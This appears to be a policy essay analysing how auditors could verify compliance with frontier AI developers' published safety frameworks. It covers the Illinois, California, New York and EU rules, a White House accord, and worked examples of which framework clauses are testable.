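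The Act punishes a developer for breaking a strong promise but not for making a weak one. For example, one developer might promise to have outsiders test every model, while another promises to "consider" outside testing where appropriate. Both would have covered the fifth topic on the statutory list. If each then released a model without outside testing, the first would have broken the law and the second probably wouldn't have, even if the two models were equally dangerous. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to weaken its promise to match the second's.

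The penalties are probably too small to drive that choice on their own. A published report that a developer ignored its own safety rules could do it far more harm through lost customers and political trouble, but that risk also gives the developer a reason to promise less.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Illinois took its list of ten topics from SB 53, and the duty to describe how the developer "approaches" them. Under SB 53, a developer must comply with its own framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor. The attorney general would have to learn of a breach in some other way, perhaps from an employee, an incident report or a contradiction between the company's published documents.

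New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes it an offence for a developer to break its own framework. It differs in requiring the developer to describe its practices "in detail".

The difference could matter a good deal to an auditor. A framework's only sentence on cybersecurity might be "We approach the security of model weights by applying controls proportionate to the risk." This arguably describes an approach, so it might satisfy California and Illinois. But it gives no detail, so under the New York wording the state could object to the document itself without first proving that the company's security was poor. An auditor could check a more detailed sentence that specified who can copy the weights, who approves each request and how often someone reviews the list. Detail doesn't guarantee high standards, however, because a developer could describe a weak security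 system at length.

Illinois requires an audit but has a looser rule than New York on what a framework must contain. New York does not require an audit. The two laws may work better together than separately, because most large developers will probably prefer to publish one framework for the whole country. That framework will have to be detailed enough for New York, and Illinois auditors could examine it from 2028.

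### A New York bill on vague promises

New York may also add an outside check. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to do so, S10373, on 15 May 2026, and it went to the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. It had not become law by July, when Latham & Watkins found nothing in New York law comparable to the Illinois audit. If the bill doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, the sponsor would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

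The New York State Senate bill (2026) makes clear what the auditor examines. It defines a "third party verifier" as someone a developer engages to verify its compliance with its own framework. Each year, the verifier would report whether the developer had complied and list any instances in which it had not. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials conflicted with the verifier's findings.

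The verifier's most unusual task would be to assess the criteria themselves, by reporting where the framework "may require additional clarity and detail in order to better assess compliance". An auditor who finds a vague criterion would normally settle the matter with the client in private. Under S10373, the verifier would put the problem in the report, which the state could read in full. The bill wouldn't force the developer to fix the wording, but a developer whose verifier criticised the same sentence year after year could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem.

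Under this rule, a verifier could report that a framework is vague, but not that it is weak. Suppose a framework says the developer will halt a release only after a model has given ten different novices working instructions for a biological weapon. That commitment is already clear, so the verifier would only check whether the threshold had been reached.

The bill would also give the state a larger role than Illinois does. By July 2028, the state office that administers the RAISE Act would have to adopt rules on accrediting verifiers, how much access they get and the minimum content of their reports. From 2029, developers could hire only accredited verifiers. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from taking a job with a frontier developer for some time after they leave. It would review its rules every year to close any gaps in verification. This answers the "no standards" objection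 more convincingly than a delay would, because it gives a named body a task and a deadline.

### The European Union

Cooley groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the Californian and New York laws because all of them generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. The AI Act goes further, because Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk regardless of what the provider has promised in a framework.

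The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a framework that covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines its own tiers of risk and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also regularly review both the adequacy of the framework and its own compliance with it. The code provides for outside evaluators in many cases, but they test models and don't audit compliance with the framework.

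The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even for a company just large enough to need an Illinois audit, the maximum EU fine is roughly fifteen times the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation.

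Breaking one's own framework is not a separate offence in the EU, though it would be useful evidence that a developer had failed to manage its risks. Complying with a weak framework shouldn't be a complete defence, because the Commission could accept that a developer had kept every promise and still conclude that it had not done enough to mitigate a risk. Illinois auditors and the attorneys general of the three states do not have this power under the states' frontier AI laws. It is unclear whether the Commission will use it, since it would need enough technical expertise to challenge a developer's judgement about its own model.

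### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report by the conservative news site The Western Journal, quotes much of it. Under the accord, each company is to have four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

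The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The accord names some areas that the controls should cover, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but it leaves the company to decide what the controls should achieve. If a company intends its monitoring system to review 1% of conversations, and the system does so, it is operating as intended. State law does require the company to publish what it intends, which lets outsiders dispute targets like this one.

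The accord also has no legal force. It imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), so the accord may not change much for them.

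Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The criticism is correct, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) similarly reports that the accord doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

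Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. Illinois has already legislated for some of these. Such rules would make assessors more likely to find a broken control and report it honestly, but they would help less when a control works as designed and was never strong enough. Desai recommends "defined criteria" and warns that customers could mistake a narrow favourable report for a wider endorsement, but does not propose that anyone other than the developer set the criteria.

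The companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" for safety. Illinois will require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and will require auditors to follow "best practices". The Act defines neither phrase. If the companies' meetings produce the first detailed guidance on frontier AI safety, developers could influence the standards used to audit their own frameworks.

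## Deciding whether a safety framework is fit to audit against

Nobody outside a developer vouches for the quality of its safety framework, so an auditor must decide clause by clause which promises can serve as criteria. In current frameworks, most procedural promises qualify, such as how often the developer will publish a risk report, but most promises about how dangerous a model may become before the developer acts do not.

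### Which document, and which sentences in it

A developer may have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. According to OpenAI (2026), the older framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond current law. An auditor who read only the new document could miss those practices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework. The audit contract should therefore give a version and a date.

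Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document.

The auditor then has to work out which statements are promises. Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column of a table and "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" in the next. Much of the strictest language is in the recommendations. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models could automate AI research show that even insiders with the highest level of access could not use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's controls bind its chief executive too. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so ignoring one would not breach the policy. It does promise to discuss in its Risk Reports, where relevant,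 whether it believes it is meeting them, and an auditor can check that the discussion is there.

Optional wording makes other sentences hard or impossible to audit. Anthropic says it "may" give public notice when it substantiates a breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, so it complies whether or not it gives notice. It also says it will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for feedback on a draft Risk Report, so an auditor would probably have to see several reports without any feedback before calling that a breach.

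### Relevance and completeness

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a good example of a relevant criterion, because a regulator or a customer can act on the information that a model has reached it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

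A criterion can be precise but have little relevance. xAI's August 2025 framework required models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Any competent auditor could check the result, but passing would be little evidence that the model can be trusted. I expect some auditors would accept this criterion anyway because it is so easy to test.

Completeness depends on which risks the users expect the framework to cover. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks as the EU code (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control), so its list of topics is complete for users who start from that code. The Preparedness Framework alone would be incomplete for them. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk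 in the April 2025 version. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds the omission odd but grants that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own. Anthropic's definition supports the omission, since it reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Illinois's definition includes some cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the policy could be complete by Anthropic's definition but incomplete by Illinois's. OpenAI's announcement about Astra, less than two months after version 3.4 took effect, makes the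 omission harder to defend to the general public. An auditor should at least ask for Anthropic's separate compliance document before accepting the policy as complete.

### Reliability

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Two auditors with the same reports would agree on whether Anthropic had kept this promise, but they might disagree on whether a report makes a "strong argument" for safety, the standard Anthropic uses throughout its recommendations.

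In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic made all eight claims and gave evidence for each, but specialists have to judge whether they add up to a strong argument, and they may well disagree. Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

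Putting a number in the clause doesn't necessarily solve this. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, one of the most detailed in any framework, can be reached in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, for which Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate.

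In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

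Anthropic described the acceleration as less than twofold in the public version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

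METR published that review on 5 November 2026, together with a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

Part of the disagreement comes from the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The study estimated the pace at roughly double the earlier one, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and rewording the clause would not narrow that range. But the wording adds further disputes, because the auditor must decide what progress without AI would have looked like, how much of the doubling is "substantial" and when an expectation is firm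 enough to count. If the threshold is clear, an auditor who can't tell whether it was crossed can report that the evidence is inconclusive, but more evidence won't resolve what an unclear threshold means.

### Neutrality

Anthropic promises to discuss in each Risk Report any goals it missed on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety improvements. This criterion is neutral because the company has to report the result even when it is embarrassing.

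Requirements that depend on competitors are more doubtful as audit criteria. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

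Anthropic makes a different kind of conditional promise. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's reason for such conditions is that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That may be good policy, but it makes auditing harder because the developer decides whether the condition holds, and it saves time and money if it decides it can relax or drop a commitment. An auditor can't inspect competitors' unreleased models to check that decision. An auditor could still check part of OpenAI's clause by finding out whether the company had relaxed a requirement without announcing it. Anthropic's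 clause gives an auditor less to check, because the duty to delay ends when the company's beliefs change.

### Understandability

Anthropic requires that the people who conduct outside reviews of its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company and no family or romantic relationship or shared home with anyone who works there. Readers can understand that rule without technical knowledge.

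The research threshold is much harder to follow. On 9 November 2026, in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus for investors, it wrote that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is going. Few investors would have worked that out from the two documents.

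### Could two different accounts both be compliant?

ICAEW offers a test for laws that may be too vague to use as criteria, and the same test works on a safety framework. The auditor considers whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared" under the law. If so, the law needs more detail before anyone can audit against it.

Anthropic's November statements, for example, leave room for dispute over when an outside review is due. The company must obtain one for any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. It calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the research threshold. Suppose the next report covers Mythos 5.2 and is heavily redacted. Anthropic could say that no review is due because it has not concluded that this model crosses the threshold. A critic could reply that one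 is due because Anthropic has declared the threshold met. Both readings fit the wording, and the choice between them could determine whether any outsider sees the full evidence. An auditor should get Anthropic's interpretation in writing before the report comes out.

Most clauses are quicker to test. The promises below are real and the facts are invented.

| Promise | Invented facts | Accounts that fit the wording | Suitable as written? |
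|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Reports came out five months apart | On time | Yes |
| Anthropic: "promptly" investigate reports of noncompliance | The investigation began after four weeks | Prompt for a complicated case, or late | No |
| OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | Safeguards stopped 95 of 100 test attacks | Sufficient, or insufficient because five succeeded | No |
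| G42: an outside compliance audit every year | No audit for 20 months | A breach | Yes |
| xAI: regular reviews of its own compliance | Reviews took place three years apart | Regular but infrequent, or not regular | No |

A deadline and a stated measure help make a framework fit to audit against, though they may not be enough. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

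An auditor could easily confirm the dates. But the goal required the internal findings to be "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic didn't specify in the goal how many minor jailbreaks equal one serious one. The goal also covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties in the comparison targeted the biological weapons safeguards, so the auditor would want to know how Anthropic had dealt with chemical weapons.

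ICAEW's test detects vague clauses but not lenient ones. A model that lies 49% of the time clearly meets xAI's 2025 limit, so nobody could write a second account in which it doesn't. Clauses that depend on the company's own opinion can also pass the test too easily. Anthropic treats a Risk Report as "significantly redacted" if its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer (who runs the policy), its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) judges that it is. If none of them has judged this, the only possible account is that the report is not significantly redacted, even if most of it is blacked out.

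### What published scores can tell an auditor

Outside researchers have scored frameworks too, which can help an auditor find the weak clauses. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, with 21 indicators between them. The criteria cover how effective a framework would be if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The paper suggests assigning grades through surveys, structured rounds of expert opinion or audits.

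*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which leaves an auditor with nothing to compare a risk estimate to.

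In each case the scorers chose the criteria themselves, as the Future of Life Institute did for its index. The 2025 study drew on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Having outside scorers choose the criteria keeps developers from marking their own work, but the criteria don't come from a law or a recognised standard-setter, and different researchers could reasonably have given more weight to other things. Scores also combine how good a framework's promises are with whether they can be tested, and an auditor has to keep those questions separate. A framework can lose marks for accepting too much risk even though every promise in it is testable, or gain marks for covering a topic in language nobody could test. I wouldn't use a total score to accept or reject a framework. The marks on individual criteria are more useful, because they can show an auditor which clauses to read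 first.

### When only part of the framework is suitable

An auditor who finds unsuitable clauses can ask the developer to clarify them, leave them out of the audit or decline the work.

Clarification is the best choice when the developer knows what it meant but didn't write it down. ICAEW advises auditors to consider consulting the company and, where appropriate, the users of the report before going ahead. The timing of the clarification also matters. Ten working days would be a fair definition of "promptly" if Anthropic set it before the auditor opened the files. But if Anthropic chose a 30-day limit after learning that its slowest investigation had taken 29 days to start, it would be fitting the criterion to the result.

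The second choice is a partial audit, which ISAE 3000 allows. Anthropic has already limited its yearly outside review to its policy's "main procedural commitments". Anthropic doesn't list them, so the reviewer should agree on a list with the company and publish it.

An auditor could probably test six of the eight governance measures in Anthropic's policy largely as written. These include sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, giving the board quarterly updates on reported noncompliance, and publishing every new version of the policy by the day it takes effect. The other two, on briefing the trust and on internal reviews, are harder to test because they require only that Anthropic act "regularly". The audit would not cover whether any model had crossed a capability threshold, whether the arguments for safety were strong, or how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was.

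Some clauses can't be separated neatly. The auditor could check that Anthropic sent a report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board, as the policy requires. But the duty to have a review depends on the research threshold, which is outside the audit. The auditor would have to either accept Anthropic's decision on the threshold and say so in the audit report, or leave out the review procedure too.

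Under paragraph 29 of ISAE 3000, the auditor also may not agree to change the scope or other terms of the work without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence gathered before a change. Otherwise, a developer that learned in March that it had missed a deadline could have the deadline removed from the audit in April. If the auditor discovers an unsuitable clause only after starting, paragraph 42 requires the auditor to discuss with the client whether the problem can be fixed. The auditor then decides whether to continue and whether to mention the matter in the report.

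The auditor should decline the work when the audit would leave out what users most want to know about and the developer won't let the report say so. Paragraph 26 also bars the auditor from accepting work if the client's limits on scope would prevent the auditor from reaching any conclusion, unless a law requires the audit. For example, if a developer asks for an audit of its safeguards but withholds all the test results, the auditor should refuse, even if the framework is clear.

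### Whether the science is too young for precise criteria

Developers can object that nobody yet knows enough about AI risk to write precise criteria. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough.

Anthropic's own history supports the objection. Its earlier rules required it to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities and to keep a sixfold safety buffer. It dropped both in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can go out of date and that the science could not support a confident choice of buffer. It also doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Under the old rules, an auditor might have reported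 a breach because a team used 0.8% of computing power, although nobody could have shown that 1% was any safer.

The objection is sound for risk thresholds, but it doesn't justify vague procedures. A developer can replace "promptly" with a number of days, or "regularly" with "every quarter", without any advance in risk science. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the first version of the policy contained procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, alongside its capability levels. The current version has many more that an auditor could test.

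An audit of procedures alone can miss errors in a risk assessment. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. An auditor can verify that both of them approved it, that they had the internal feedback and that the board received the papers, without checking whether the assessment is right.

A developer can improve a framework by writing a precise rule for what happens while the science is uncertain. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had. If a framework treats "cannot rule out" as reaching the threshold, the stronger safeguards are due from the first date. If it requires a positive finding, they are due 25 days later. A developer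 can choose between these rules without knowing how dangerous the model is, and an auditor could test compliance with either.

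## Turning a framework into requirements an auditor can test

A hypothetical AI developer promises in its safety framework to "test frontier models before deployment". In one year it releases six new models and eight substantial updates to existing models. It tests all six new models but only three of the updates. Its compliance rate is 100% (6 of 6) if updates don't count as models and 64% (9 of 14) if they do.

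The auditor can't choose between these results without deciding what "models" means. The developer set the criteria by writing the framework, but whoever decides whether an update counts as a model is also setting them. Outsiders may never learn of that decision if it appears only in the audit contract or the auditor's notes.

### Three ways to assess compliance

According to Homewood and colleagues, a reviewer can grade the commitments in a framework as written, translate them into controls, or translate them into processes with maturity levels.

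A reviewer who uses the framework as written marks each promise as pass or fail, or as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This method takes the least work because nobody has to write an intermediate document. It also lets outsiders match each grade to a sentence in the framework. But if a promise is vague, the grade depends on the reviewer's interpretation, so two reviewers with the same records could mark the hypothetical developer "compliant" and "partially compliant". The grades also give the developer little help in improving its procedures, which Homewood and colleagues think could reduce compliance in the long term.

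A control framework is more specific. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that modifies risk. The company lists its objectives, meaning what must be true for it to keep each promise. For each objective, it then identifies existing controls or designs new ones, and puts them in place before the review. It can hire a professional services firm to help. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and notes any deviations.

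In the paper's mock example, the objective is that a model's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe, remains accurate after release. Five controls support it:

- two team members monitor the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
- the company reviews its threat model every quarter
- the team meets to discuss the safety case after each release.

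Staff can follow controls like these more easily than a vague promise, and a reviewer can tell the company exactly which one failed. Finance and technology companies already use control frameworks, so a developer can draw on existing standards and expertise. The drawbacks are the cost, the possible need to rewrite the controls for later reviews, and the risk that rigid controls will slow the company's response to new dangers. A company could have all five controls in place and still have an inaccurate safety case, for example if both monitors missed a new way to misuse the model. An auditor should therefore ask whether the company could miss an objective even with every control in place.

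A process maturity framework grades how well a company runs a process. Homewood and colleagues apply a five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors to a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, a company does little or no forecasting. At level 2, it repeats its forecasts, perhaps every quarter, and gives them some role in management decisions. At level 3, it forecasts consistently and fully integrates the results into preparedness decisions. At level 4, it also gets outside feedback and measures its accuracy, and at level 5, it consistently matches the best forecasters. The company chooses a target, often level 3, and complies if it reaches that level.

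This method suits complex or loosely defined processes and encourages a company to keep improving between reviews. But it is expensive to set up and maintain, and it may favour long-running process work over a single fix that would solve the problem. Companies rarely use it to assess compliance.

Choosing a target level is another way to set the criteria. A developer that makes quarterly forecasts and gives them some weight in its decisions passes if its target is level 2 and fails if its target is level 3. The level number also means little without the name of the scale. *AgentStripes* (2026), a paper on maturity models for AI agents, describes an international standard with six levels, from "incomplete" to "innovating".

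### Minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive reviews

Homewood and colleagues combine these methods with other choices into three packages. The "Big Four" are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports, process documents and staff interviews | Also observation of daily work, system logs and technical tests |
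| Assessment | Framework as written | Light-touch control framework | Detailed control framework |
| Disclosure | Public statement that a review took place | Overall result in public; summary for key stakeholders | Summary in public; detailed results for key stakeholders |
| Response to noncompliance | No delay to any release or other work | Some releases or other work wait until the company fixes problems in a few key areas | The same, but for a wider set of key areas |
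| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

No package includes a maturity framework. Compliance needs only one level, so defining several probably goes beyond what a compliance review requires.

A company can mix the packages, but some combinations don't work. A reviewer who sees only organisation charts and board minutes can't test most controls, so an evaluation firm would add little there. A company that eventually wants a detailed control framework may do better starting with a light-touch one than grading its promises as written.

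Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious package for a first review. However, the minimalist package would provide very little assurance about the hypothetical developer. The reviewer would probably find a testing policy and published test results for the six new models, but might never learn that five updates were released untested. The public would read only that a review had taken place.

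The more ambitious package would be more likely to uncover the untested updates, because the reviewer could interview the staff who released them. It would also bring in technical expertise that accounting firms lack. However, evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research often already work with developers. Homewood and colleagues count these relationships as an advantage, but they also advise companies to avoid reviewers who sell them other services, including model evaluations. An evaluation firm that had tested any of the six models shouldn't decide whether its own tests were good enough.

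### Writing the promise out

The hypothetical promise leaves five questions open. The requirements below are one way to answer them.

| Question | Testable requirement |
|---|---|
| What counts as a model? | Every new model, and every update that involves further training or gives a model new tools |
| Which test? | The full set of tests in a named document, including 40 hours of expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, on the version the developer will release |
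| By when? | Before anyone outside the testing team uses the model, including other employees |
| What record proves it? | A report with the version number and results, which the head of safety signs and dates before release |
| What counts as a deviation? | Any release that misses any of these requirements |

To see how much these answers matter, suppose all eight updates involved further training. Only three of them were tested. Two of those received only a short automated test, and the third met every requirement. Three of the six new models also met every requirement. Employees used two others for weeks before anyone tested them, though the tests finished before the public release. The only evidence that the sixth was tested is an engineer's message that it had passed.

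| How strictly the auditor reads the promise | Only new models count | Updates count too |
|---|---|---|
| Any test before public release, with any evidence | 6 of 6 (100%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Only the full test counts | 6 of 6 (100%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| The test must come before use by employees | 4 of 6 (67%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| The developer must have a signed and dated report | 5 of 6 (83%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
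| All of these requirements apply | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The developer's conduct is the same in every row, but the result ranges from 100% to 29%. Smaller changes in wording can also change the result. For example, the developer might count only updates that used at least a tenth of the original model's computing power. If four updates qualify, including the three it tested, the first row's 64% becomes 90% (9 of 10).

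The definition of a deviation has a similar effect. If the developer exempts urgent security fixes, and two of the five untested updates were such fixes, it can report that it tested 9 of 12 (75%). Auditors also often tolerate a small error rate. EY allowed up to 5% when it audited the Google Play app store under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms (Google, 2025). That limit makes sense for thousands of user complaints, but one miss in 14 releases is already 7%, so a 5% limit would allow none.

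The auditor also needs a complete list of releases. A developer would improve its score by leaving an untested update off the list, so the auditor should compare the list with the developer's technical records of what it released. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a related check to confirm that the system the developer tested matches the one it deployed.

The strictest reading of this promise isn't always the best. A developer that had to run 40 hours of expert testing on every minor correction might put off corrections that would make its models safer. Even under the strictest reading, the developer could release a model that did badly in its tests, because it promised only to test.

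### The basis of preparation

Accountants record choices like these in a document called a basis of preparation. ICAEW explains that management writes one when a law or regulation is too vague to serve as criteria. The document sets out how management has applied the rule to the company and why. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the rule and the basis of preparation.

ICAEW's *Banking regulatory ratios*, a guide to assurance on measures of banks' financial strength, says that where a rule allows different courses of action, management should have a clear rationale for the one it chose. Management should also consider the authority of any guidance it relies on, since clear guidance from a regulator carries more weight than an example of good practice. ICAEW suggests keeping the criteria in a single document when they come from several sources.

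The hypothetical developer would list the five requirements in its basis of preparation, with a reason for each. It might explain that an update counts as a model if it involves further training, because training can add dangerous abilities, but that a new colour scheme for the app doesn't count. Readers could then see why the developer scored 29% and not 100%.

Usually, a company that writes a basis of preparation is interpreting somebody else's rule. If a bank misreads a capital requirement, for example, its regulator may correct it. An AI developer wrote the promise itself, so it can more easily claim that a convenient interpretation is what it meant. The auditor can still compare that interpretation with the ordinary meaning of the words and with the developer's other statements. A developer that told customers last year that it tests every update would struggle to justify an interpretation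 that excludes updates.

### Who should do the translating

The developer is the obvious candidate to set the criteria because it knows its own systems and procedures. Audits under the Digital Services Act show how this might work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a large platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. An auditor who finds the platform compliant but has remarks on a benchmark can conclude "positive with comments". Deloitte, which carries out such audits, notes that the final rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. Many audit providers and platforms had recommended basing the criteria on the companies' benchmarks.

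The law behind the Google Play audit, for example, requires platforms to let users communicate with them "directly and rapidly". Google defined rapid communication as a process whose steps "do not hinder submitting the communication". This benchmark covers how easily a user can send a message but not how soon anyone replies. EY, the auditor, concluded that Google Play had complied, but warned in its report that different acceptable benchmarks can produce "materially different measurements".

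In its first DSA audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added the company's definitions where they existed. For example, Facebook had defined "without undue delay", in the rule on handling users' complaints, as 72 hours. Holznagel argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that this approach assesses compliance with the company's interpretation of the law instead of the law itself. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* is more favourable, treating such definitions as an important way to clarify expectations and a chance for others to agree on shared ones.

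Publishing the definitions helps, since anyone can now argue that 72 hours is too long, but a platform can pass its audit whether or not anyone does. The same would apply to the hypothetical developer, whose customers are more likely to read the promise to test frontier models than the definition that excludes updates. An internal audit team could challenge that definition before an external auditor arrived, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found internal audit almost entirely absent from the twelve frameworks.

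Instead, the auditor could turn the framework into testable requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditors should be free to choose their own metrics and success criteria, without having to validate the company's preferred approach. Holznagel gives a modest example from FTI Consulting's audit of the social network X. FTI used readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were in clear language, and disclosed its benchmark. An auditor with this freedom could count the hypothetical developer's updates even if the developer objected.

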